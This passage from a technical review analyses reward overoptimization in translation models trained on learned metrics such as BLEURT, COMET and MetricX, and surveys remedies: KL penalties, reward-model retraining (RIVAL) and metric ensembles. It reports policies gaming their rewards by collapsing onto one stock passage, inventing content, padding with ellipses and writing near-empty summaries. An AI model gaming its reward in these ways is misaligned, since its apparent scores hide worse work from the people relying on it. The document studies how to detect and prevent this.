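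In one experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chatbot on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty and rose to 16.81 with a KL penalty. The 16.81 is for the best of several penalty weights, chosen using the true reward, which nobody has in real training.

Training a metric on human ratings may make its agreement with humans fall further on unfamiliar text. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) compared metrics on biomedical texts, a subject missing from the usual rating data. Metrics trained on ratings lost much more of their agreement with humans than word-overlap metrics or metrics that use only pretrained embeddings. These texts were ordinary translations, and outputs that exploit a metric can differ far more from the rating data.

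### How a rare exploit takes over

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy near the outputs that the metric scores reliably. How well this works depends on the penalty's weight $\beta$, and the ideal result has an exact formula. For one source sentence, training maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof of the optimum:

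1. Since $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into $-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$.
2. The products $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ generally don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total $Z$ gives a probability distribution, $\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$.
3. In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$.
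4. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only if $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

With reward $r$ and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, ideal training multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalizes. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the original policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. If the metric is wrong, the policy updates on false evidence. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward, however rare they were under the original policy.

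If an exploit has an original probability of 0.001 and a reward 2 points above that of every other output, its weight at $\beta=1$ is 0.001 × e² ≈ 0.0074. All other outputs have a combined weight of 0.999, so the exploit makes up 0.7 percent of outputs. At $\beta=0.2$, its weight is 0.001 × e¹⁰ ≈ 22, and it makes up 96 percent.

Real outputs also include good translations that deserve a high reward. Suppose 10 percent of the original outputs are good and score 1.5 points above the mediocre ones, while the exploit still scores 2 points above the mediocre ones:

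| β | Good | Mediocre | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 10% | 89.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 33% | 66% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 30% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 89% | 0.4% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 40% | under 0.1% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 99.5% |

The average reward rises in every row, but the share of good translations rises and then falls sharply. This is overoptimization, and one small group of outputs that the metric overrates is enough to cause it.

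An exploit can become common in training even if the original model rarely produced it. If all other outputs have equal rewards, an exploit with a small original probability $p$ makes up half of the outputs once its reward exceeds theirs by about $\beta\log(1/p)$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. This threshold is $6.9\beta$ for an output with a probability of one in a thousand and $13.8\beta$ for one in a million. With the weight of 0.01 that Liu and colleagues used, the thresholds would be 0.07 and 0.14. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so these numbers don't apply exactly to their runs, but they show that such a small penalty can prevent little.

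### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the result of perfect training, but a real policy has to sample an exploit before training can reward it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token sequences that a reward model scores highly. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under a chat model, and it scored less than 3 points above the chat model's average. According to the formula, $\beta$ would have to be below roughly 0.002 for this sequence to dominate the policy, and even then no training run would ever sample it.

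Real training also stops early, often long before the policy reaches the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping at the same KL distance. The penalty yields more proxy reward at that distance but no more true reward. Short runs may therefore be harmless more because the policy has not moved far than because the metric is sound.

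Networks also learn some distributions more easily than others. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small $\beta$ can make a policy collapse onto a few outputs, because a single fixed text is much easier to learn than the full range of good texts. The argument is qualitative, but it is consistent with the behavior of the BLEURT-trained model, which gave a third of its inputs the same translation.

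Kwa and colleagues also study when a KL penalty is enough, treating the reward as true quality plus an error. If large errors are rare enough (light-tailed) and independent of quality, weakening the penalty keeps improving the optimal policy, assuming quality has no upper limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. For instance, an output with a reward of a million would add 10 to the average if it appeared once in 100,000 samples.

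This extreme case can't occur with metrics that have a bounded scale, such as MetricX. But the reassuring result for light-tailed errors doesn't automatically apply to them, because it assumes that errors are independent of quality, and in the table above the worst output has the largest error.

### Three sources of misplaced reward

The formula takes the metric's mistakes as given. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) traces these mistakes to three problems in the metric's training data: systematic annotation errors, patterns that happen to accompany good ratings, and kinds of output that the data doesn't cover.

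They reproduced each problem with Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. The policy receives the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid and fills in the rest. The reward is a classifier's estimated probability that the full grid is valid. Training uses REINFORCE with a KL penalty.

| Problem in the classifier's data | Test accuracy | Average reward in training | Valid grids |
|---|---|---|---|
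| annotation errors | 99.3% | rises above 0.8 | under 15% |
| accompanying pattern | 99.9% | about 0.96 | about 7% |
| missing cases | 96.5% | rises above 0.8 | under 10% |

The figures in the second row cover only the first 1,500 training steps.

To study annotation errors, Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on a million labelled grids, with 500 invalid ones mislabelled as valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The classifier then accepted all 1,000 invalid full-length grids ending in 7 that they tested. During reinforcement learning, the share of outputs ending in 7 rose to around 85 percent. The errors made up only 0.05 percent of the data, but they all followed one pattern, and no correctly labelled grid contradicted it. Random mistakes at the same rate would probably have done much less harm.

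The formula doesn't fully explain this result. A grid ending in 7 scores about as well as a valid one, so it shouldn't overtake valid grids unless those were rare to begin with, which they may have been. A model given ordinary training on the positive examples solved 74.7 percent of the puzzles, but validity stayed below 15 percent throughout reinforcement learning, so either the policy collapsed almost at once or its samples were poor from the start. A grid also needs only one particular digit to end in 7, while a correct solution can take 45 digits that all have to fit together.

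For the second problem, the classifier trained on 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones. In 99.9 percent of the invalid grids, the last nine numbers included a repeat, so checking those nine for repeats was nearly as good as checking the whole grid. The policy learned to avoid these repeats, but 92.8 percent of its outputs without them were still invalid. Those invalid grids received an average reward of 0.983, compared with 0.999 for valid grids.

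Pang and colleagues found similar patterns in real translation ratings. They used Chinese–English MQM data to train a metric that estimates whether each token lies in an error-free passage. Raters had left 98.3 percent of ellipses ("...") unmarked. After training on this metric, the policy used an ellipsis in more than three quarters of its translations, and its BLEU score never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before. In another run, the policy overused "conduct", writing that countries had been able to "conduct the evidence" of a virus.

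These patterns may not be the whole cause. Pang and colleagues don't report the overall share of tokens that were free of errors. If it was about 95 percent, as it was for "conduct", then that word was rated no better than the average token. Their formula also adds up the token rewards, so any extra token that looks error-free raises the total, and an ellipsis is an easy one to add. Averaging the rewards over the length of the output would show how much of the effect came from summing them.

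A classifier can fail on cases missing from its training data. In one example, every grid in the data ended in 1. The classifier misjudged only one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in another digit. An ordinary test set has the same gap as the training data, so it can't reveal this weakness.

In a cruder example from summarization, the reward was a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to a set of articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, but the policy learned to write summaries of at most two tokens over 90 percent of the time. The classifier may even have scored these correctly, since a nearly empty summary contains little that could be false, but faithfulness alone was the wrong thing to reward.

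The third example trains a German–English model with a small version of BLEURT as the reward. Only 58 of the 247,157 rated translations used to train BLEURT had more than 40 percent repeated three-token sequences. When the model translated sources of over 180 tokens, outputs with this much repetition averaged 42.7 on BLEURT, and those with less than 20 percent averaged 42.3. Repetition in translations of these long sources grew as training raised the BLEURT score, even with a strong KL penalty. The other experiments that used BLEURT as a reward for translation into English looked fairly harmless, but so few sentences are this long that a test-set average would barely reflect the damage.

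Yan and colleagues attribute the hotel reviews produced under BLEURT to a bias in its training corpora. If they are correct, the reviews would belong with the accompanying patterns. Wrong-language output under MetricX fits better with the missing cases, since the synthetic examples in its training data didn't cover it.

Pang and colleagues generally chose the penalty weight that gave the highest reward, which favours exploits. Their experiments therefore show that a very accurate classifier can mislead training, but not how often this happens. They suspect that if one exploited word were blocked, the policy would only switch to another. As a remedy, they discuss having people rate the policy's latest outputs and retraining the reward on those ratings, but hiring translators to do this is expensive.

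### Retraining the reward model as the translator changes

*RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the translators with a stronger model, GPT-4o. (This is not the team that trained summarizers on BERTScore.) The main task was translating Chinese video subtitles into English with Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model. A 72-billion-parameter reward model learned to score GPT-4o's "strong" translations above Qwen's own "weak" ones.

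The reward model chose correctly in 99.5 percent of pairs. But when Li and colleagues used it for GRPO without updating it, the translation model learned to add content missing from the source. The reward kept rising, while in GPT-4o's evaluations the translations first approached the strong ones and then fell further behind. All the pairs came from the same two models, so a reward model could reach high accuracy by separating GPT-4o's writing from Qwen's by style, without learning much about translation quality.

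RIVAL updates the two models in turn. In the formula below, $r$ is the reward model, $\pi$ the translator and $P_{\text{strong}}$ the distribution of strong translations:

$$\min_{r}\max_{\pi}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_{\text{strong}}}[r(x,y)].$$

1. The current translator translates a set of sources, and Li and colleagues discard results that are very similar to the strong translations.
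2. The reward model trains to score the strong translations above the remaining ones. Some outputs from earlier rounds stay in the data, so that old exploits keep their low scores.
3. The translator trains with GRPO on the updated reward model, which stays fixed during this step.
4. The next round begins with new translations.

The stated objective also includes a KL divergence penalty, but Li and colleagues set its weight to 0 in practice. They therefore rely mainly on the changing reward model to prevent exploits, with help from a very low learning rate.

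The table shows the subtitle results. GPT-4o scored accuracy, completeness, coherence and style from 1 to 4.

| Model | GPT-4o average | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| supervised training on strong translations | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| RIVAL, round 1 | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| RIVAL, round 2 | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| RIVAL, round 3 | 3.53 | 66.49 |

Updating the reward model helped in the second round, when the translator outperformed supervised training. In the third round, the average score from GPT-4o fell while the COMETKiwi score rose, and accuracy dropped from 3.28 to 3.06. Li and colleagues say that a reward based only on ranking does too little to keep the translator from drifting.

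For news translation between English and Chinese, they added a second output to the reward model that predicts the BLEU score. From English to Chinese, BLEU fell from 33.3 to 30.1 over the three rounds without this output and rose from 34.8 to 39.4 with it. COMETKiwi rose to about 72 either way. Supervised training had already reached 38.8 BLEU and 71.4 on COMETKiwi, so the final gain over it was small. On English to German, which wasn't in the training, the version with BLEU prediction got worse in every round but still did better than the supervised model.

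Li and colleagues don't report how often the translator invented content after each round, so they can't show whether RIVAL removed that exploit. A new exploit replacing an old one could explain the third-round decline on subtitles, but so could other causes. GPT-4o is not an independent judge, because it also wrote the strong translations. Three human annotators gave scores similar to GPT-4o's, which makes this less of a concern.

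Each RIVAL update corrects the reward model on outputs that the translator has already produced, but the next round can find errors elsewhere. Similarly, when Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET on synthetic errors, it penalized wrong numbers more but untranslated text less. RIVAL's labels also get worse as the translator improves, because the strong translation always counts as the better one, even when the translator's version is just as good. The reward model therefore increasingly has to learn differences that don't matter.

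A simulation gives better evidence on repeated retraining. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained small chat models for four rounds, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. The larger model compared pairs of the policy's own outputs, so the labels didn't depend on assuming that one source was always better. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. This suggests that retraining removes exploits faster than new ones appear, at least at first.

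The results depended heavily on which data and starting policy each round used. They were best when each reward model was trained on the data from all rounds and the policy restarted each time from the original supervised model. Policies that continued from an overoptimized version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. RIVAL carries its translator over between rounds and reuses only some old outputs, and the corresponding choices did worse in this simulation.

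## Metric ensembles as a countermeasure

Retraining a reward model on the policy's outputs can correct only the exploits that the policy has already found. A metric ensemble, which combines several metrics into one reward, could block some exploits from the start, since an output that fools one metric may score badly on another. BLEURT's hotel review fits this idea, because every other metric that Yan and colleagues tracked fell while BLEURT rose. According to human ratings, ensembles can pick better translations than single metrics. There is less evidence that they make training safe, and metrics that share a flaw give little protection against it.

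### How the combining rule decides the winner

Suppose a policy produces a faithful translation, a clumsy one and a universal translation for the same source. Suppose also that random pairs of sentences have an average raw BERTScore of 0.85, so a rescaled score of $s$ corresponds to a raw score of $0.85 + 0.15s$. The BLEURT and BERTScore values below are invented. Bold marks the winner under each rule.

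| | Faithful | Clumsy | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| BERTScore, rescaled | 0.60 | 0.54 | −0.05 |
| BERTScore, raw | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Average of BLEURT and rescaled BERTScore | **0.66** | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Average of BLEURT and raw BERTScore | 0.83 | 0.80 | **0.86** |
| Average rank | **1.5** | 2.5 | 2 |
| Worst rank | **2** | 3 | 3 |

BLEURT scores the universal translation 0.15 higher than the faithful one, and rescaled BERTScore scores it 0.65 lower, so the faithful translation has the higher average. With raw BERTScore, the 0.65 gap shrinks to about 0.10, which is less than BLEURT's 0.15, so the universal translation has the higher average. Rescaling can therefore change which candidate has the highest average, even though it never changes how BERTScore alone ranks them.

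Averaging ranks removes this problem. BLEURT ranks the universal translation first, the faithful one second and the clumsy one third. BERTScore ranks the faithful one first and the universal one last on either scale, so the faithful translation has the best average rank. But ranks discard the distances between scores, which is why the universal translation comes out ahead of the clumsy one. This matters less with more candidates, since a universal translation might then rank last of 128 on BERTScore instead of last of three.

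Standardizing each metric's scores within the group before adding them also removes the differences in scale between metrics. The totals are then 0.47 for the faithful translation, −0.05 for the universal one and −0.42 for the clumsy one.

The worst-rank rule scores each candidate by its worst rank. It agrees with the average rank here, but the two can differ when several metrics share a flaw. Suppose we add two metrics that order the candidates exactly as BLEURT does. The universal translation now has ranks of 1, 3, 1 and 1 (average 1.5), and the faithful one has 2, 1, 2 and 2 (average 1.75). The average rank now favors the universal translation, while the worst-rank rule still chooses the faithful one. The drawback of the worst-rank rule is that a low rank from a single metric can eliminate a candidate. Among 128 candidates, a translation that three metrics rank first and a fourth ranks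 70th loses to one that all four rank 60th.

### Training on BLEURT with a second metric

After the English–German model collapsed under MRT with BLEURT as the reward, Yan and colleagues repeated the run with two ensembles, BLEURT with BERTScore and BLEURT with COMET. Neither run collapsed. The entropy of the output sentences was 11.55 with either ensemble, the same as for the human references, compared with 6.58 with BLEURT alone.

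The entropy figure shows only that almost all the outputs were different. A policy that produced a different bad sentence for every source would have the same entropy.

The other metrics are better evidence. With BLEURT and BERTScore as the reward, scores on COMET and UniTE, which were not part of it, improved considerably, with little loss on the word-level metrics. With BLEURT and COMET as the reward, the COMET and UniTE scores each rose by about 14.5 percent, again with little loss on the word-level metrics. Training on COMET alone raised even the COMET score slightly less, and it lowered BLEU much more.

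By a rough calculation, even a 6 percent weight on COMET in a weighted average with BLEURT would have been enough to make the collapsed policy score worse than the original one. BLEURT scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, so the 15 percent rise during the collapse was at most about 0.13, while COMET fell by about 2.1 in the same run.

This result covers only one exploit of BLEURT, which COMET scores very badly. Training on both metrics still rewards any output that both overrate, and these runs may have been too short for the model to find one, since the collapse under BLEURT alone came late in training. Yan and colleagues list step counts for the single-metric runs but not for the ensembles. They also tested the ensembles in only one translation direction.

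### Mixing in the likelihood loss

Their other repair keeps BLEURT as the only metric and adds ordinary training on references:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}.$$

The second term is the negative log-likelihood of the reference. As its share grew, the damage to the other metrics shrank and then disappeared. The best values of $\lambda$ were 0.6 and 0.4, where the metrics trained on human ratings improved and the others held steady.

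The likelihood term penalizes collapse heavily. If a policy puts 99 percent of its probability on one stock passage and scales everything else down equally, each reference becomes about a hundred times less likely, which adds log 100 ≈ 4.6 to its loss. Averaged over a 25-token sentence, the increase is 0.18 per token, which still exceeds the possible BLEURT gain of about 0.13.

Yan and colleagues also compared the mixed loss with an early checkpoint of the BLEURT-only run, from before the collapse. The checkpoint had gained more on BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, but its BLEU and BERTScore had fallen. The likelihood term therefore makes training more stable, with somewhat less improvement on the learned metrics. It needs no second metric, so it is the simpler fix when references are available, but it can't be used when a policy trains on untranslated text.

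### Human ratings of ensembles in decoding

The best evidence on ensembles from human evaluation comes from decoding. In a 2024 experiment, researchers sampled 128 translations of each source text from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, and used various metrics to choose one. They compared these choices with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step and involves no metric.

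Reference-based metrics chose by MBR decoding and QE metrics by re-ranking. The ensembles combined these in two ways:

- Rank averaging orders all the candidates by each metric and takes the one with the best average rank. The main version left out metrics whose licences restrict commercial use, which excluded xCOMET and COMETKiwi. Another version also left out word-overlap metrics.
- Two-step selection uses QE metrics to narrow the candidates to 32, then applies MBR decoding. One version used only MetricX and its QE form, and the other used several unrestricted metrics.

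Raters used MQM to mark errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs: English to German, Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam, and Chinese to English. The same rater judged every translation of a given source. The table gives error scores averaged over all six pairs; lower is better. "Other" covers style, terminology and local conventions.

| Output | Total | Accuracy | Fluency | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
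| Greedy decoding | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Human reference | 1.80 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| MetricX | 1.59 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| MetricX-QE | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Two-step, MetricX only | 1.53 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Two-step, several metrics | 1.27 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Rank average | 1.27 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Rank average, no word overlap | 1.28 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

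Neither form of MetricX beat greedy decoding, and MetricX-QE was significantly worse. The main rank average lowered the error score from 1.52 to 1.27 (p < 0.001). It scored better than greedy decoding in all six language pairs, though only slightly for Chinese to English (2.49 versus 2.56). Only the gains for Swahili and Malayalam were individually significant.

The researchers tested the other single metrics on fewer languages, and these didn't generally beat greedy decoding either. COMETKiwi raised the error score for English to German from 2.22 to 2.96. For Malayalam, IndicCOMET, a version of COMET for Indian languages, raised the score from 1.74 to 2.29. Exceptions included MetricX for Hindi, which lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.70 and did as well as the best ensemble.

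Selecting translations with MetricX reduced errors of style and terminology but increased errors of meaning. Selecting them by rank average reduced both kinds.

In one of the Chinese sources, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. Selecting by either MetricX or the largest xCOMET gave a translation in which the seller says they "don't have it in stock yet". The rater gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy, the equivalent of two major errors. MetricX, where lower is better, scored it 0.26, compared with 0.66 for the greedy translation. COMETKiwi and COMET scored it worse than the greedy translation, by 0.13 and 0.06. Selecting by rank average gave "The seller said not yet, it will be shipped in the afternoon." An ensemble should provide this protection, but one of only MetricX and xCOMET would have failed here.

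These results differ from the earlier experiment by Freitag and colleagues, in which MBR decoding with BLEURT alone reduced translation errors. The newer paper suggests that translation models have since become so fluent that selecting by a metric can improve little. Greedy output from Gemini had fewer errors than the human references overall, including fewer fluency errors. If selection by a single metric mainly improves fluency and style, the loss in accuracy now outweighs the benefit.

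### Hybrid rewards in recent training runs

Several projects have used combined rewards in reinforcement learning, though not always to prevent exploits. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to reason about a sentence before translating it. They used GRPO without a KL penalty on 13,130 examples of English–Chinese translation in both directions. The reward was a format reward plus either BLEU, COMETKiwi or the unweighted sum of the two. The table shows the smaller model's results from English to Chinese.

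| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.90 | 52.05 | 67.13 |
| BLEU | 33.70 | 60.58 | 65.67 |
| COMETKiwi | 24.32 | 69.75 | 76.92 |
| BLEU and COMETKiwi | 36.27 | 65.05 | 72.10 |

Training on the combined reward led to a higher BLEU score than training on BLEU alone. It also gave the highest average over the three metrics, 57.81 compared with 57.00 for COMETKiwi alone, but two of those metrics are components of the reward. On xCOMET, the only metric outside the reward, training on COMETKiwi alone scored almost five points higher. This lead doesn't settle which translations are better, because xCOMET may overrate some of the same outputs as COMETKiwi.

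This comparison suggests that a learned metric can protect against the weaknesses of BLEU. With BLEU as the only reward, the BLEU score more than doubled while xCOMET fell slightly below its starting value. Adding COMETKiwi to the reward raised xCOMET above its starting value. The 7-billion-parameter model had the same problem when translating from Chinese to English, where training on BLEU alone lowered COMETKiwi from 68.27 to 65.35 and xCOMET from 84.99 to 82.12.

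The COMETKiwi experiment doesn't test whether adding a second metric prevents exploits, which is the protection that matters most for learned rewards. Training on COMETKiwi alone raised BLEU by more than eight points, so the model hadn't collapsed and there was no obvious exploit for BLEU to prevent. A proper test would start with a metric and a policy that reliably produce an exploit, as the BLEURT experiment did, and then add a second metric.

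Garcia-Estrada and colleagues said they meant their reward, the average of LaBSE and COMETKiwi, as a safeguard. Before training, they tested it on 50 sources in each language, each with six translations of graded quality. They tried five weightings of the two metrics, and the average correlation between reward and quality rank was between −0.90 and −0.94, where −1 would be perfect because rank 1 is the best. Weighting made little difference overall, though for Yoruba LaBSE alone did clearly better than COMETKiwi alone (−0.94 versus −0.81).

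They also found a correlation of only 0.528 between the two scores on 5,060 translations by the original model into four languages, and concluded that the two metrics aren't redundant. That is a fair conclusion about ordinary translations, but two metrics can also correlate weakly because one is noisy. The graded translations and the model's ordinary output also may not contain the exploits that training would find.

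Training separately with LaBSE and with COMETKiwi could show whether combining them protects against reward hacking, but Garcia-Estrada and colleagues leave this to future work. They suspect that some reward hacking occurred despite the combination. For Yoruba, the larger model's chrF++ score rose by 0.12 while its score on the reference-based COMET fell by 0.006, though both changes are too small to support a firm conclusion.

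### When metrics share their errors

An ensemble works only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. But many learned translation metrics build on the same pretrained models, and most train on human ratings from WMT.

A simple model shows how much this costs. Suppose each of $k$ metrics equals true quality plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

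$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

Averaging five metrics cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single metric's if their errors are independent, but only to 60 percent if the errors have a pairwise correlation of $\rho = 0.5$. At that correlation, adding more metrics can't bring the variance below half.

In the decoding experiment, combining MetricX with its own QE form gave an error score of 1.53, no better than greedy decoding, while the two-step ensemble of several metrics reached 1.27. For Chinese to English, the Kendall's tau correlation with MQM ratings was 0.252 for MetricX and 0.291 for MetricX-QE. Their average had 0.287, slightly below MetricX-QE alone. Averaging two sizes of xCOMET with COMET reached 0.346, compared with 0.335 for the best of those three alone. These differences are small, and they come from translations that metrics had already selected, but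 they fit the expectation that closely related metrics add little to each other.

Yan and colleagues found particularly strong correlations between BLEURT and BERTScore and between COMET and UniTE. They attribute this to each pair's shared pretrained model, BERT for the first and XLM-RoBERTa for the second. In translation out of English, BLEURT had serious flaws but still had a correlation of 0.82 with BERTScore.

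Yet BERTScore prevented BLEURT's collapse. The two metrics evidently give similar scores to most outputs and very different scores to the hotel review, so their high correlation did not predict how well they would work together. For the same reason, the lower correlation between LaBSE and COMETKiwi does not guarantee protection. Protection depends on how the second metric scores the first one's exploits. BERTScore matches tokens with the reference and was never trained on ratings, which may have mattered more than the pretrained model it shares with BLEURT.

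Some flaws come from a metric's inputs, so every metric with the same inputs shares them. Adding more QE metrics, for example, doesn't give the reward any information about which language the user asked for. Language and word-alignment checks, like the ones Liu and colleagues added to MetricX, are more useful here than another QE metric. Metrics trained on the same ratings have a similar problem, since they may all miss a kind of error that the raters overlooked.

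### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers have tested ensembles more thoroughly on chatbots than on translation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of a small reward model on identical data, varying only the random seed, which affects the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, both to label the training data and to measure true quality. In some runs, they made 25 percent of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human raters.

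They compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

The third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement, with a weight of $\lambda$. With invented scores and $\lambda = 0.5$, a good response and two exploits compare as follows:

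| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fools one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fools all five | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Averaging the models' scores rewards an exploit that fools only one model, while the other two rules reject it. None of the three rules rejects an exploit that fools every model, because the models' scores agree.

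In best-of-*n* selection with up to 12,500 samples per prompt, the worst-score and penalty rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. The ensembles improved final quality over single reward models by about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, for which Coste and colleagues used PPO, the method that GRPO simplifies. Without a KL penalty, the worst-score and penalty rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced quality considerably. Ensembles and KL penalties therefore seem to work better together than either does alone.

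The translation results call for caution because an ensemble that holds up under selection can still fail under reinforcement learning, which can move the policy much further. Coste and colleagues give the KL divergence of best-of-*n* selection as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 3.9 for the 128 samples in the decoding experiment and 8.4 for 12,500 samples. Some of their PPO runs went past 150, although they measured the divergence differently for those runs.

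Their setup also makes one kind of shared error unlikely. They mislabelled examples at random, so the labels contained no systematic rating error for all five models to learn. On the other hand, translation metrics differ in design as well as random seed, so their errors may overlap less than those of five near-identical models.

The worst-score rule needs care with translation metrics because BLEURT and raw BERTScore, unlike copies of one reward model, don't produce scores on similar scales. In the example with three translations, the lower of the two scores is 0.72 for the faithful translation, 0.66 for the clumsy one and 0.84 for the universal one, so the rule picks the universal translation. With rescaled BERTScore, it picks the faithful one. Taking the worst rank instead of the worst score avoids this dependence on scale.

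### What an ensemble costs

Ensembles add the most computation in MBR decoding. Comparing each of 128 samples with the other 127 takes 16,256 scores per source for one metric and 81,280 for five. Two-step selection, which scores 128 samples with one QE metric and then compares the best 32 with each other, takes only 128 + 32 × 31 = 1,120 scores. The two-step ensemble of several metrics matched the rank average in the human ratings, so saving this computation need not reduce quality.

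A training run needs far fewer scores per source because each metric scores each sampled output once. Memory is often the bigger problem. MetricX-24 has 13 billion parameters, more than the 8-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained with it. A second metric of that size would have to run alongside both. BLEU needs almost no extra memory or compute, and BERTScore adds only a small network. But both need reference translations, so neither can be used when a policy trains on untranslated text.

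Ensembles of reward models can save compute in another way. Coste and colleagues point out that fine-tuning several copies of an existing pretrained model takes little compute compared with pretraining a larger one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the compute further by attaching three output layers to a single shared network. This version reached about the same true reward as three separate models. It needed one pass over the training data, while the separate models needed three each, or nine in total. The experiments used reward models with 1.3 billion parameters and a larger reward model as the judge. Sharing almost the whole network should also make the three scores more likely to be wrong together, so an exploit that inflates one score may well inflate the others.

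## Judging a metric-trained system with a related metric

After training on one metric or an ensemble, researchers usually check whether the translations improved by scoring them with a metric that wasn't part of the reward. This check can fail if that metric makes the same mistakes as the reward. When an NLLB model trained on a reference-free version of COMET collapsed, its average score on reference-based COMET still rose, while its BLEURT score fell by 18 points.

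### How an inflated score spreads to a second metric

The model of correlated errors used above for ensembles also applies here, with error variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$. Assume in addition that everything is normally distributed, that true quality $q$ has a variance of 1, and that the errors are independent of it. If choosing translations by one metric, $M_1$, raises its average by $G$, the expected changes in quality and in a second metric, $M_2$, are

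$$\Delta q = \frac{G}{1+\sigma^2}, \qquad \Delta M_2 = \frac{1+\rho\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\,G.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, a gain of 2 on the first metric comes with a real gain of 1 and a gain of 1.5 on the second metric. The second metric is more accurate than the first but still overstates the real gain by 50%. It would be right on average only if the two metrics' errors were uncorrelated.

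The second metric can even score an exploit above average when its quality is below average. If an output's quality is 1 below average and the first metric's error is +3, the first metric scores it 2 above average. The second metric's expected error is then +1.5, so its expected score for the output is 0.5 above average.

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) found such reversals in the human ratings of Gemini's translations described earlier. For four combinations of metric and language pair, raters judged the selected translations significantly worse than greedy output, while other neural metrics scored them significantly better.

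### Interference in filtering and decoding

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference, which occurs when a system's output is evaluated with the same metric that shaped it, or a closely related one. They studied two cases in translation between English and German and between English and Chinese.

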